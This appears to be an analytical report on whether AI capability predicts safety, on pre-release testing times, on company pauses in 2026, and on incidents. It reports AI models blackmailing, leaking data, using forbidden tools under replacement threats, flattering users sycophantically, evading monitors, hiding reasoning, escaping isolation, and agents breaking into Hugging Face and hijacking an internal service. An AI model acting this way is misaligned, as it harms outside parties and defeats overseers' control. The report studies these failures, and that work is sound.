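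| Model | R-Judge (harmless records recognised) | InjecAgent | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Mistral-Large | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.24 |

The model that ranks safest differs from benchmark to benchmark. Llama-3.1-8B has the best AgentHarm score of the eighteen models but the worst R-Judge score. GPT-4.1-nano is the best at resisting hidden instructions but ranks thirteenth on AgentHarm.

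A shortage of test questions can't explain why the three benchmarks disagree. When Wang and colleagues split each benchmark in half, the halves ranked the models almost identically, so each benchmark measures something consistently, but they measure different things. Among 19 models, AgentHarm scores had a correlation of +0.72 with resistance to jailbreaks in a separate test, after an adjustment for capability. Both tests concern compliance with harmful requests, so the correlation supports AgentHarm as a measure of compliance, but not of safety in general.

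The scoring rule can matter as much as the benchmark. R-Judge's official score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct. A model that labels every record unsafe catches all the unsafe ones. Since 52.7 percent of the records are unsafe, 52.7 percent of its labels are correct, and its F1 is 2 × 0.527 / 1.527, or 0.69. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower than that, although all of them distinguished safe from unsafe records to some extent.

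F1 has a correlation of +0.76 with MMLU scores, but the share of harmless records that models recognise has a correlation of only +0.16. Depending on which measure they use, researchers could report from the same answers that more knowledgeable models are much safer or that knowledge hardly matters.

Ren and colleagues found an even larger gap between two measures of calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Across language models, the popular Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, because it also rewards correct answers. A measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of 0.20.

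Researchers disagree about which benchmarks measure capability and which measure safety. GPQA is half of the capability measure in the study by Wang and colleagues, but Ren and colleagues examined it as a safety benchmark because its creators meant it for research on supervising AI systems with more knowledge than their supervisors. Ren and colleagues also examined Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, as an alignment benchmark, but a later study of how agents behave under pressure used it to measure capability.

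### Incapable models that look safe

A weak model may avoid doing harm because it lacks the ability to complete harmful tasks. AgentHarm, for example, counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. In InjecAgent, Llama-3.1-8B produced a usable answer in 116 of 300 cases and resisted the hidden instructions in 32 percent of those. If unusable answers count as safe, its score rises to 74 percent, and if they count as successful attacks, it falls to 12 percent. More capable models tended to give more usable answers, so the way unusable answers are counted also affects the correlation between capability and safety.

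Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, designed a benchmark to separate the two explanations. They collected 700 risky moments from real phone use, such as a screen demanding payment for a subscription when the user has only asked to download a song. An agent might ask the user before paying, which is safe, or tap the subscription button, which is unsafe. Tang and colleagues classify scrolling around or tapping something irrelevant as a third outcome, a failure to do anything useful.

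The study tested eight agents and compared the results with how well each agent did ordinary phone tasks. It reports two of the four correlations in the table below, and the other two can be calculated from its published rates.

| What counts as a good result | Correlation with general phone-use ability |
|---|---|
| Taking any relevant action, safe or unsafe | +0.91 |
| Taking the safe action, as a share of all moments | +0.62 |
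| Taking the safe action, as a share of relevant actions | +0.24 |
| Not taking the unsafe action | about 0 |

All four rows describe the same agents at the same moments. AutoGLM 9B, the weakest agent on ordinary tasks, shows why the rows differ so much. It avoided the unsafe action in 90.5 percent of cases, second-best of the eight agents, but it took the safe action in only 19 percent and did nothing relevant in most of the others.

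An experiment by Tang and colleagues supports this explanation. When they removed the screenshots in 200 cases, the share of unsafe actions fell from 13 to 4 percent on average. This was clearly not because the agents had become more careful, since their rate of failing to do anything useful rose from 35 to 77 percent.

Counting only relevant actions prevents agents from scoring as safe through incompetence, but it creates a selection problem. AutoGLM took a relevant action at only about 195 of the 684 moments used in the main analysis, and those may well have been the easier ones. This makes its score hard to compare with that of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which took a relevant action at about 495. Across all eight agents, the correlation between general ability and safe choices is 0.24, with a confidence interval from about -0.56 to +0.81. Without AutoGLM, it rises to 0.71. The correlation is therefore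 weak support for the paper's claim that general ability doesn't reliably predict safe choices. Individual cases support the claim better. MobileAgent 3.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 did almost equally well on ordinary tasks, but MobileAgent chose safely in 31 percent of its relevant actions and Claude in 88 percent.

Safety scores also depend on the mix of cases tested. In 102 moments where the safe and unsafe choices were both taps on clearly separate parts of the screen, 80 percent of MobileAgent's relevant actions were safe. That subset excludes cases where the safe choice is to refuse a harmful instruction, and MobileAgent complied in more than two-thirds of those cases.

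### Why the studies seem to clash

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve models as agents under pressure. Each model had a task and two tools for completing it. The permitted tool always returned an error that wasn't the model's fault, while the forbidden one worked. Up to twelve messages then put the model under growing pressure, for instance from deadlines or threats to replace it. A model failed a scenario if it ever used the forbidden tool, and failure rates ranged from 10.5 percent for OpenAI's o3 to 79 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

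Sehwag and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.10 between Chatbot Arena ratings and safety, although one of their captions says the correlation is with the failure rate, which would reverse its sign. The correlation is so weak that its sign hardly matters. They conclude that capability is "largely decoupled" from the tendency to misbehave, but a sample of twelve models is too small to establish this.

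The next table compares some of these results. Wang and colleagues reported their own intervals, and the others come from Fisher's method.

| Study | Measure of safety | Models | Correlation with capability | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | 26 | -0.67 | -0.84 to -0.38 |
| Wang and colleagues | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | 40 | -0.16 | -0.54 to +0.22 |
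| Sehwag and colleagues | Not using a forbidden tool under pressure | 12 | +0.10 | -0.50 to +0.64 |
| Tang and colleagues | Safe choices among relevant actions | 8 | +0.24 | -0.56 to +0.81 |
| Wang and colleagues | Resisting jailbreaks | 41 | +0.34 | +0.03 to +0.60 |
| Ren and colleagues | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 26 | +0.82 | +0.64 to +0.92 |

A true correlation of 0.1 or 0.2 would fit all of the middle four rows, so they are compatible. The top and bottom rows do conflict, but both come from one study that used the same models and capability score, and they differ only in the measure of safety. A test of ethics measures a kind of knowledge, and a model can score well on it and still flatter the user.

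Some benchmarks define safety in a way that links it to capability. *LPS-BENCH* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests computer-using agents for nine kinds of risk in long tasks, including inefficient planning that wastes resources and doing dependent steps in the wrong order. Better planners should do better on both, however willing they are to do harm. A positive correlation between capability and safety on such a benchmark would be good for users but weak evidence about whether more capable agents are more willing to do harm.

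The design used by Sehwag and colleagues may have the opposite bias. The agent has to collect information before it can use the permitted tool, but it can use the forbidden tool without any. A weak agent that can't work out how to use the permitted tool can still use the forbidden one, so incompetence could make it look unsafe.

Small changes to that test also change how the models rank. Gemini 2.0 Flash used the forbidden tool in 3.7 percent of scenarios without pressure, the third-lowest rate of the twelve models, and in 77.8 percent under pressure, the second-highest. The rate for OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 15.8 to 59.3 percent when the forbidden tool had a harmless-sounding name, even though the warnings about it stayed the same.

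The correlation also depends on which models a study includes. Ren and colleagues included models ranging from Qwen-1.5 0.5B-Chat, which has half a billion parameters, to Mixtral 8x22B. Such models will score differently on nearly any test that requires understanding a question, which tends to push correlations away from zero. Among models with similar abilities, differences in how developers trained them matter more. The correlation among only the most capable systems is therefore likely to be weaker than in a study of models of all sizes, and a trend among older models may not continue among newer ones.

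### Several models from one developer

All these intervals treat each model as a separate piece of evidence, except a few that Wang and colleagues calculated by resampling developers. But models from one developer often share training data and safety training. If a company trains six models to refuse in the same way, testing all six provides less information about safety training in general than testing six models from six companies.

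The failure rates reported by Sehwag and colleagues cluster by developer. Google's three models failed in 68 to 79 percent of scenarios, and OpenAI's four in 11 to 46 percent. Differences between developers account for about 71 percent of the variation in failure rates. If failure rates were unrelated to developer, the expected figure would be 36 percent, because grouping twelve models by five developers would account for some of the variation by chance.

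OpenAI made six of the eighteen models that Wang and colleagues compared, and Meta and Mistral made three each, so three companies made two-thirds of them. When the researchers left out one developer at a time, the correlation of +0.02 moved to between -0.22 and +0.39. The ordinary interval of -0.45 to +0.48 treats all eighteen models as independent. If models from the same developer were perfect copies, they would count as only eight independent data points, and the interval would widen to about -0.69 to +0.71. The truth is somewhere between these extremes, so the ordinary interval is probably too narrow.

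Comparing models from the same developer removes some of the differences in money and methods that confuse comparisons between companies. Wang and colleagues made this comparison for the six developers with at least four models in their larger collection. More capable models were better at avoiding blackmail and leaks at Anthropic (+0.71) and OpenAI (+0.59), but worse at Meta (-0.40), Google (-0.60), Qwen (-0.90) and Mistral (-1.00).

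Each of these correlations comes from only four to eight models, so even the large ones are weak evidence. With four models, chance alone produces a perfect correlation, positive or negative, one time in twelve. The average correlation across the six developers, weighted by their number of models, was only -0.14. Capability and good behaviour may go together at some companies and not at others, perhaps because some put more safety training into their best models, but there are too few models to tell.

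Differences between developers are clearer. Among three models with about the same capability score, o3-mini avoided blackmail and leaks in 99 percent of decisions, Grok-4.3 in 70 percent and DeepSeek-V3 in 19 percent. After adjustment for capability, the developer accounted for roughly a third of the variation in models' rankings on this test and more than half on resistance to jailbreaks. Among these models, the developer is a better predictor of safety than the capability score. Wang and colleagues rightly don't claim that the developer causes the difference, since MMLU and GPQA may miss abilities that matter to agents.

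A study needs about 85 independent models to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3. The largest comparison by Wang and colleagues had 41 models from 12 developers. Adding more models would help less than their number suggests, because most of those available would come from the same few companies and so would not be fully independent.

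## Company records of testing time, release pace and pauses

To learn whether competition has reduced safety testing, researchers need company records or accounts from testers. Benchmark scores for a finished model don't show how long its developer tested it or why testing ended. Company records and testers' accounts both exist for some recent models, but they don't fully agree.

### The Financial Times report and OpenAI's reply

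In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time and resources it gave to safety testing. Eight people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that testers had recently had just days to evaluate new models, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary on Investing.com. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) says the company used to allow months. The report mainly compared o3, which OpenAI was about to release, with GPT-4, which testers had for six months. The newspaper's sources said OpenAI was hurrying to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*.

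OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the story a week later, a spokesperson pointed to OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the updated Preparedness Framework, which doesn't give the length of o3's testing.

Days are a poor measure of testing effort, so the point about automation is fair. Fifty people testing for two weeks do as much work as four people testing for 25 weeks, and automated tests can run overnight. But some problems may take time to find, however many people look. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* reports that GPT-4's testers found some dangerous capabilities only after two months of testing.

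OpenAI had committed to specialised tests for misuse, such as giving a model extra training in biology to see how much it could then help someone build a weapon. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models, and automation can't explain that gap either. The report of missing tests is easier to check than the claims about deadlines, and The Decoder notes that the safety report for o3-mini gives such a result only for the older GPT-4o.

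Eight sources who agree are good evidence that some testers had very little time, but weaker evidence of how much time testers usually had. People unhappy about a deadline are more likely to talk to a journalist, and all eight sources may have described the same few releases. They also may not have known why managers set the deadlines.

This testimony can look like a measurement when it is repeated. A table in the EA Crux Project's *Lab Behavior & Industry* shows testing times of more than six months for GPT-4 and less than a week for o3, and lists the change as a "95%+ reduction". The percentage is correct for a fall from 26 weeks to one, but the two periods come from different kinds of source and may cover different testers. At least one outside group had access to o3 for more than a week.

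### What the published dates show

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, lists the testing periods that companies and outside testers had disclosed. It is the nearest thing to a dataset of these periods. The table gives the periods for METR, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI, a government body) and SecureBio, which tests for biological risks.

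| Model | Release | Outside tester | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI | Less than a week |
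| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

These periods don't show a steady decline. METR's time with OpenAI's models rose from about a week to about three weeks between September 2024 and August 2025, a span that includes the month of the Financial Times report. UK AISI's time with Anthropic's models fell the following winter. The evidence for a long-term decline comes almost entirely from GPT-4, and even there the published record is vague. In its system card, the document a developer publishes about a model's testing, OpenAI says it began recruiting outside experts about seven months before the launch, but not how long any of them had access.

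All the outside testing periods in the list were shorter than 20 business days, the minimum that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes as appropriate for most evaluations of severe risks. In one case, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, received its first version of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before launch and declined to give a formal assessment because developing the experiments would have taken too long.

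miclchen compiled the list with the help of an AI model, checked only parts of it, and warns that undisclosed periods may differ. Companies may be readier to disclose a long period than a short one, in which case the typical period is shorter than the list suggests.

In July 2026, some outside testers said they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. This is again testimony, and miclchen's entries stop in April 2026, too early to confirm it. A week of access may also allow much less than a week of testing, because the testers said they often share one connection to the model and quickly reach a usage cap. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testers have to stay on good terms with the companies because the companies provide access voluntarily. That gives testers a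 reason to complain less.

The pace of releases is better documented. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) used an archive of benchmark results kept by Epoch AI, a research institute, to estimate the median interval between advances at each of eight leading laboratories. The intervals ranged from about 2.6 to 4.8 months. These figures cover 2023 to 2026 as a whole, so they don't show whether the pace has quickened. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, told staff in a July 2026 memo that release cycles "have come down greatly" and that coordinating safety work was harder than ever. The memo is quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure*. Chen's access to the schedules makes him a better witness than most, but the memo includes no figures.

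Release dates don't measure how long companies test their models, because a company can finish every safety test and still hold a model back from Europe for legal reasons. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* compares release dates between markets and finds that companies delayed or withheld 11 percent of releases in the EU and 7 percent in the UK, relative to the United States.

The date of a system card also doesn't establish when safety testing ended. Google published a six-page card for Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks after making the model publicly available, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). Bankston, an AI governance expert, told Fortune that Google might not have finished its safety tests, or might have finished them and decided to hold the results until the model reached all its users. Counting the three weeks as missing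 test time assumes the first explanation.

### What written policies show

A 2025 OpenAI clause covers relaxing the company's safety requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without them. This is direct evidence that OpenAI expects competition to affect its safeguards. Anthropic gave similar evidence in 2026, when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which had included a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reported that the new version dropped the pledge and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. These admissions are more believable because they bring the companies little good publicity.

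But these are statements of intention. Showing that OpenAI's clause made AI less safe would require a case in which a rival released such a system, OpenAI then dropped a requirement it would otherwise have kept, and more harm followed. A company might also never use its clause, or the clause might only put into writing what the company would have done anyway.

Companies' conduct has departed from their policies in both directions. Anthropic paused some of its training in the summer of 2026, within months of dropping its pledge. In the other direction, safety experts claimed in February 2026 that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards against misalignment that its framework required, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026). OpenAI disputed that the framework required them in that case. A policy's text is a poor measure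 of a company's conduct if outsiders and the company can't agree on what it requires.

### What a sound study would need

A study of whether shorter testing makes models less safe would need data on how much testing each release received, preferably measured in hours of work, computing power used and planned tests skipped. It would also need a count of the problems found after release, and a comparison group of similar releases whose testing the developer didn't cut. Research on drug-review deadlines has come closer to this than any research on AI.

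Problem counts need adjusting for the number of people who use each model. For example, a model tested for four weeks might have 20 known problems and 10 million users, while one tested for a week has 100 known problems and 100 million users. The second has five times as many problems but half as many per user.

A product's record of flaws also depends on how closely people look for them. *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two security vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent. CAISI's team at first thought that attackers couldn't exploit them, but then combined them with another technique into an attack that worked about half the time. If the team had stopped earlier, the product's record would have been better without the product being any safer.

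Capability is a confounder because developers are likely to test a model longer if they think it is dangerous. Longer testing could therefore be correlated with more problems, even if it prevented some. Release date can also be a confounder. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found a rank correlation of -0.61 between release date and the rate of safety violations across 72 models, so later models tended to violate safety less often. If testing periods shrank over the same years, shorter testing would appear to make models safer.

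Even with perfect records, there would be few releases to compare. At the pace in Epoch's archive, eight laboratories together make roughly 20 to 37 advances a year. Detecting a correlation of 0.3 requires about 85 independent cases, which would take at least two to four years to collect.

Developers can check a single release with less work. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a method in which a developer takes real conversations with earlier models, has the new model write the next reply, and counts how often it misbehaves. The developer can use this to predict the rate of misbehavior before release, then compare the prediction with the rate users encounter. If predictions were less accurate after shorter testing, that would be evidence that haste had reduced what developers knew about their models.

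### Incident databases and safety ratings

Incident databases collect reports, often from the press, of harm caused by AI systems. Safety ratings assess companies' safety practices. Each source contains some of the data needed for the study.

| What the study needs | Incident databases | Company safety ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Testing effort for each release | No | Partly, mostly from the companies' own accounts |
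| Problems found later | Only those that someone reports | Not in the testing and policy scores discussed here |
| Comparison group | No, since they list cases where something went wrong | Other companies, which differ in many ways |
| Adjustment for capability and usage | No | No |
| Adjustment for how closely people look | No | No |

The lack of adjustment for scrutiny is a serious problem because a company that looks harder for incidents will find more of them. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI reviewed its models' activity and informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. A database that added these cases would show a surge in incidents partly because OpenAI had searched for them, and a rival that never searched would look safer by comparison.

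Companies sometimes document a failure of their own testing, which is more informative than a bare count. After its models broke into outside systems during evaluations, Anthropic acknowledged that its audits before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present", and it has since added tests for the behaviour. The admission links a later problem to a particular gap in testing, but it doesn't establish whether another month of testing would have closed that gap.

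Among ratings, the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index comes closest to recording testing effort. The institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) reports that the longest continuous access any outside tester had before release was two to three weeks at OpenAI, three to five at Google DeepMind and more than five at xAI. It found no mention of outside testing for Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba.

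Much of this comes from the companies' answers to a questionnaire. xAI didn't name its testers, so outsiders can't ask them what they did in those five weeks. In survey answers that the Future of Life Institute (2025) published, one company likewise said it preferred not to disclose who had tested its model. A company could also improve its figure by giving one tester long access while cutting everyone else's.

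Other ratings grade companies' written policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one company 15 percent for its deployment measures and supports the score with quotations from the company's framework about filters, classifiers and human review. Such a score can show that a policy is vague, but the company could raise its score by rewriting the framework, without spending more time testing its models.

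### The pauses of 2026

The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic are the closest thing so far to a natural experiment on slowing down. In a natural experiment, an event changes one factor for reasons unrelated to the outcome, so researchers can compare cases as if someone had assigned them at random. Most of the pauses affected reinforcement learning (RL), the stage of training that rewards a model for good results.

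| Company | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | RL training on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned RL run | Until August 28 |
| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk RL environments for unreleased models | Several weeks, with some still paused on August 31 |
| Anthropic, summer | Outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models | No end date announced by August 31 |
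| OpenAI, September | RL training and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days, until October 1 |

None of these pauses stopped a whole company's work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that smaller-scale training and evaluations continued while the largest run was on hold, and Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) adds that work on customer products did too. OpenAI also paused some work on its new model, Astra, for a different reason. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that on August 7 OpenAI said it couldn't rule out "critical" hacking abilities in the model, and paused activities that didn't meet stricter security requirements.

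Anthropic published less than OpenAI. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company paused some training and briefly stopped its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says that most RL had resumed by the end of August. Outsiders can't tell what share of training had stopped. The blog post *Anthropic Has Some Alignment Problems* says the RL pause was probably smaller than OpenAI's.

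**Costs.** OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but published no total. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra's release was delayed by "a certain number of weeks". Experts told Forlini that OpenAI had probably spent $4 million to $15 million on computing to investigate the Hugging Face attack, but that figure doesn't measure the cost of a pause. OpenAI also estimated that its new monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing used by the work it monitors. If that work made up 30 percent of the company's computing, the monitoring would add 6 percent to the total. Because the monitoring continues after the pause, this extra computing counts toward the safeguards rather than the pause.

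Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, but Gizmodo's *Anthropic says it hit the brakes on AI testing following autonomous hacks* reports that this began in early April, months before the incidents came to light. Attributing all of the company's security work to its pause would therefore be just as misleading.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra behaved more safely than the older GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident, Sol tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56 percent of runs, while Astra never tried. Astra also refused 91.5 percent of disguised requests for forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59 percent for Sol.

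These results compare two models that differed in many ways besides the pause. OpenAI credits "several long-running alignment workstreams", some of which changed the data used at the start of Astra's training. The results are also limited as measures of safety. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that Astra is less likely than Sol to write incriminating information in its visible reasoning and can sometimes evade monitors when testers tell it to. In a revision six days after the launch, OpenAI added that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

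The September pause has a better-documented benefit. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems, and they found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape isolation and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these flaws before it resumed training. This improved security, though the company might have been able to run the same exercise without pausing training. Outside confirmation is incomplete, because METR and Redwood Research said they had not verified OpenAI's fixes for other weaknesses they had found in a review earlier in the year, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

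The pauses are seriously flawed as natural experiments because the incidents and alarming test results that prompted them also led the companies to add monitoring, tighten security and search their records. Any later change in safety could come from those measures rather than the pauses. Rivals that didn't pause are a poor comparison group because they also knew about the Hugging Face incident and may have tightened their own security.

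### Whether anyone could detect a two-week pause

A two-week pause is too short for the usual measures to capture the loss of capability, though that loss ought to be easier to measure than the gain in safety. Epoch's Capabilities Index combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score has been growing by about 15 points a year. If a company stopped all progress for two weeks, it would lose 15 × 2/52, or about 0.6 points.

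Epoch's revisions can produce a difference of that size. It scored OpenAI's o1 at 142.3 in one edition of its data and 142.7 in another, although the model hadn't changed. If two models' scores each shift by 0.4 points independently, the gap between them typically shifts by √2 × 0.4, or about 0.6 points. One model's revision is only a rough guide to the error, but it shows that the error could be large enough to hide a 0.6-point loss.

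The timing of releases adds more noise. At 15 points a year, a laboratory that advances every 2.6 to 4.8 months gains three to six points at a time, so small differences in release dates could hide the average loss of 0.6 points from a full two-week pause. Even if scores varied around the trend with a standard deviation of only one point, it would take about 24 separate pauses of that length to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the loss. The real pause was also partial, so its effect was probably smaller than 0.6 points. Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks, announced in November, would amount to a loss of about 1.7 points if all progress stopped, which is less than a laboratory usually gains in one advance.

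An index that shows no dip after the summer of 2026 is therefore not evidence that pausing has no downside, and a dip of half a point could not show that the downside is large.

OpenAI's records could answer the question better. After the Hugging Face incident, the company reviewed its research workloads one by one, and they restarted at different times. If it published those dates and each project's progress, researchers could compare projects that waited a few days with similar ones that waited for weeks. OpenAI gave priority to safety and alignment work, so a fair comparison would have to use projects from the same kind of research. To measure the security benefit, the company could run the same model on the same tasks in sealed copies of its old and new systems and count how often the model escapes from each.

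## What single incidents can show

Much of the argument about haste in AI development rests on single incidents, because there are too few well-documented releases and pauses to compare. One incident can show that something is possible. In July 2026, for example, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without being told to. That incident also disproves any claim that tests inside a laboratory never harm anyone outside it.

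A single incident can't show how often such incidents happen, because a rate also requires a count of the times they could have happened and didn't. It also can't show why they happen in general. Even if rushing caused one failure, it might do no harm in most releases, and most failures might have other causes.

### What a few releases can show

Suppose a company rushes ten releases and none leads to an incident. If each release has the same independent chance p of an incident, the chance of ten clean releases is (1 − p)^10, which is 5 percent when p is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 0.26. So at the usual 95 percent confidence level, the true chance of an incident per release could be as high as about 26 percent. The company would need 59 clean releases to bring that upper limit below 5 percent.

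One incident in ten releases is hardly more informative, since the 95 percent confidence interval for the rate runs from about 0.3 to 45 percent. A comparison group of the same size adds little. Even if ten careful releases led to no incidents, five of ten hasty ones would have to lead to incidents for the difference to be significant at the conventional threshold.

A single incident can still justify a modest change of opinion. Under Bayes' rule, a person multiplies the odds they give a claim by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose someone gives even odds that haste makes incidents more likely. They think a hasty release has a 20 percent chance of an incident if the claim is true and a 10 percent chance if it is false. They choose one hasty release in advance, and it leads to an incident. The incident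 was twice as likely if the claim is true, so their odds become two to one, and the probability they give the claim rises from 50 percent to about 67 percent.

However, people usually hear about a release because it failed, rather than choosing it in advance. If a reader learns only that at least one of twenty hasty releases failed, the chance of that is 99 percent if haste matters and 88 percent if it doesn't, so even odds that haste matters rise only to about 1.13 to one, or 53 percent. If the reader also knew that every failure becomes public and that only one had, the odds would instead fall to about one to five, because one failure is closer to the two expected if haste doesn't matter than to the four expected if it does.

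An incident's value as evidence therefore depends on how people heard of it. Selection on the outcome badly distorts what the public knows about AI incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. A complete log would let researchers count incidents. Investigators should also ask staff on a random sample of uneventful projects the same questions, to learn how many hurried decisions ended well.

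### Testing a causal story inside one case

Process tracing is a method for testing a causal story within a single case. The researcher divides the story into steps and works out what evidence each step should have left. A story about haste typically has three steps: the company was under pressure to move quickly, the pressure led it to skip a check or override a warning, and the harm wouldn't have happened otherwise.

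If haste caused an incident, some evidence of it has to exist. Haste is hard to blame if the company made every check it had planned and nobody raised a doubt. Political scientists call this a hoop test, because an explanation must get through it to survive. Passing isn't strong support, since companies also skip checks out of ignorance or overconfidence.

Other evidence would hardly exist if the story were false, such as a pre-launch message in which a manager tells testers to stop because a rival is about to release a model. Finding this smoking-gun evidence comes close to settling the matter. Its absence means little, because managers rarely write these messages and companies rarely publish them.

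Suppose investigators start with a 50 percent probability that haste caused a failure. If they would find a missing check in 95 percent of the failures that haste caused and in 60 percent of the others, finding one raises that probability to only about 61 percent, while not finding one lowers it to about 11 percent. If they would find a manager's message in 20 percent of the failures that haste caused and in 1 percent of the others, finding one raises the probability from 50 to about 95 percent, while not finding one lowers it only to about 45 percent.

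### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By April 27 the company could see something was wrong, and on April 28 it began restoring the previous version.

In its post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI says it thinks several changes combined to make its model more sycophantic, though each had looked beneficial alone. One change rewarded the model for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. Together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

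The explanation that haste was to blame passes its hoop tests, the checks it must pass to remain plausible. OpenAI's pre-launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk and researchers were studying related problems. Some expert testers also said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway because the standard test results looked good and users in a small trial liked the model, a decision it now says was wrong.

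There is no direct evidence that time pressure led OpenAI to override its testers. The company mentions no deadline or rival, and the reason it gives, that users had reacted well, would have been just as persuasive with another month to spare. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", which refers to users' immediate reactions to answers, not to the company's schedule.

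Anyone who blames haste is therefore inferring it, perhaps from the date. The Financial Times had reported on shortened testing at OpenAI that same month, but mainly in connection with a different model, o3. Competition could plausibly have contributed even without a deadline, since a company that competes for users has a reason to train its model on what they like. But OpenAI doesn't say that rivals influenced its choice of reward signals.

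It is also unclear whether a delay would have helped. More weeks of the same tests would probably have produced the same good results, whereas two days of public use exposed the problem. But two of OpenAI's remedies take time. It plans to try some updates on volunteers first, and it has committed to blocking launches based on its testers' judgement, even when the metrics look good. Preventing such failures may therefore require slower releases, even if nobody was in a hurry in April.

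OpenAI wrote this account itself and had little to gain from publishing evidence that it had rushed, so the absence of such evidence is only a weak sign that it hadn't. What outsiders learn also depends on what the company chooses to tell them. Willison (2025), a blogger who had called OpenAI's first explanation "relatively thin", compared the fuller one to a good post-mortem of a service outage.

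OpenAI says it had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. The most useful missing information is whether testers had similar doubts about the ones that went well. If they did, overriding such doubts was routine and usually harmless. If they had doubts only about this update, the company ignored an unusually good warning. OpenAI could publish this comparison without revealing anything about how it trains its models.

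### The Hugging Face incident

The record of the Hugging Face incident is much longer. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. In its technical report, OpenAI describes several warnings that came before the attack:

- In late May, an internal team noticed an agent communicating with others through an improvised message board, and cases of agents using the internet without permission.
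- On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced it to an ExploitGym test and advised that there was no need to stop the test.
- On July 5, after an internal service had failed, responders found that agents had taken control of it. They made repairs, and hacking tests resumed on July 7.

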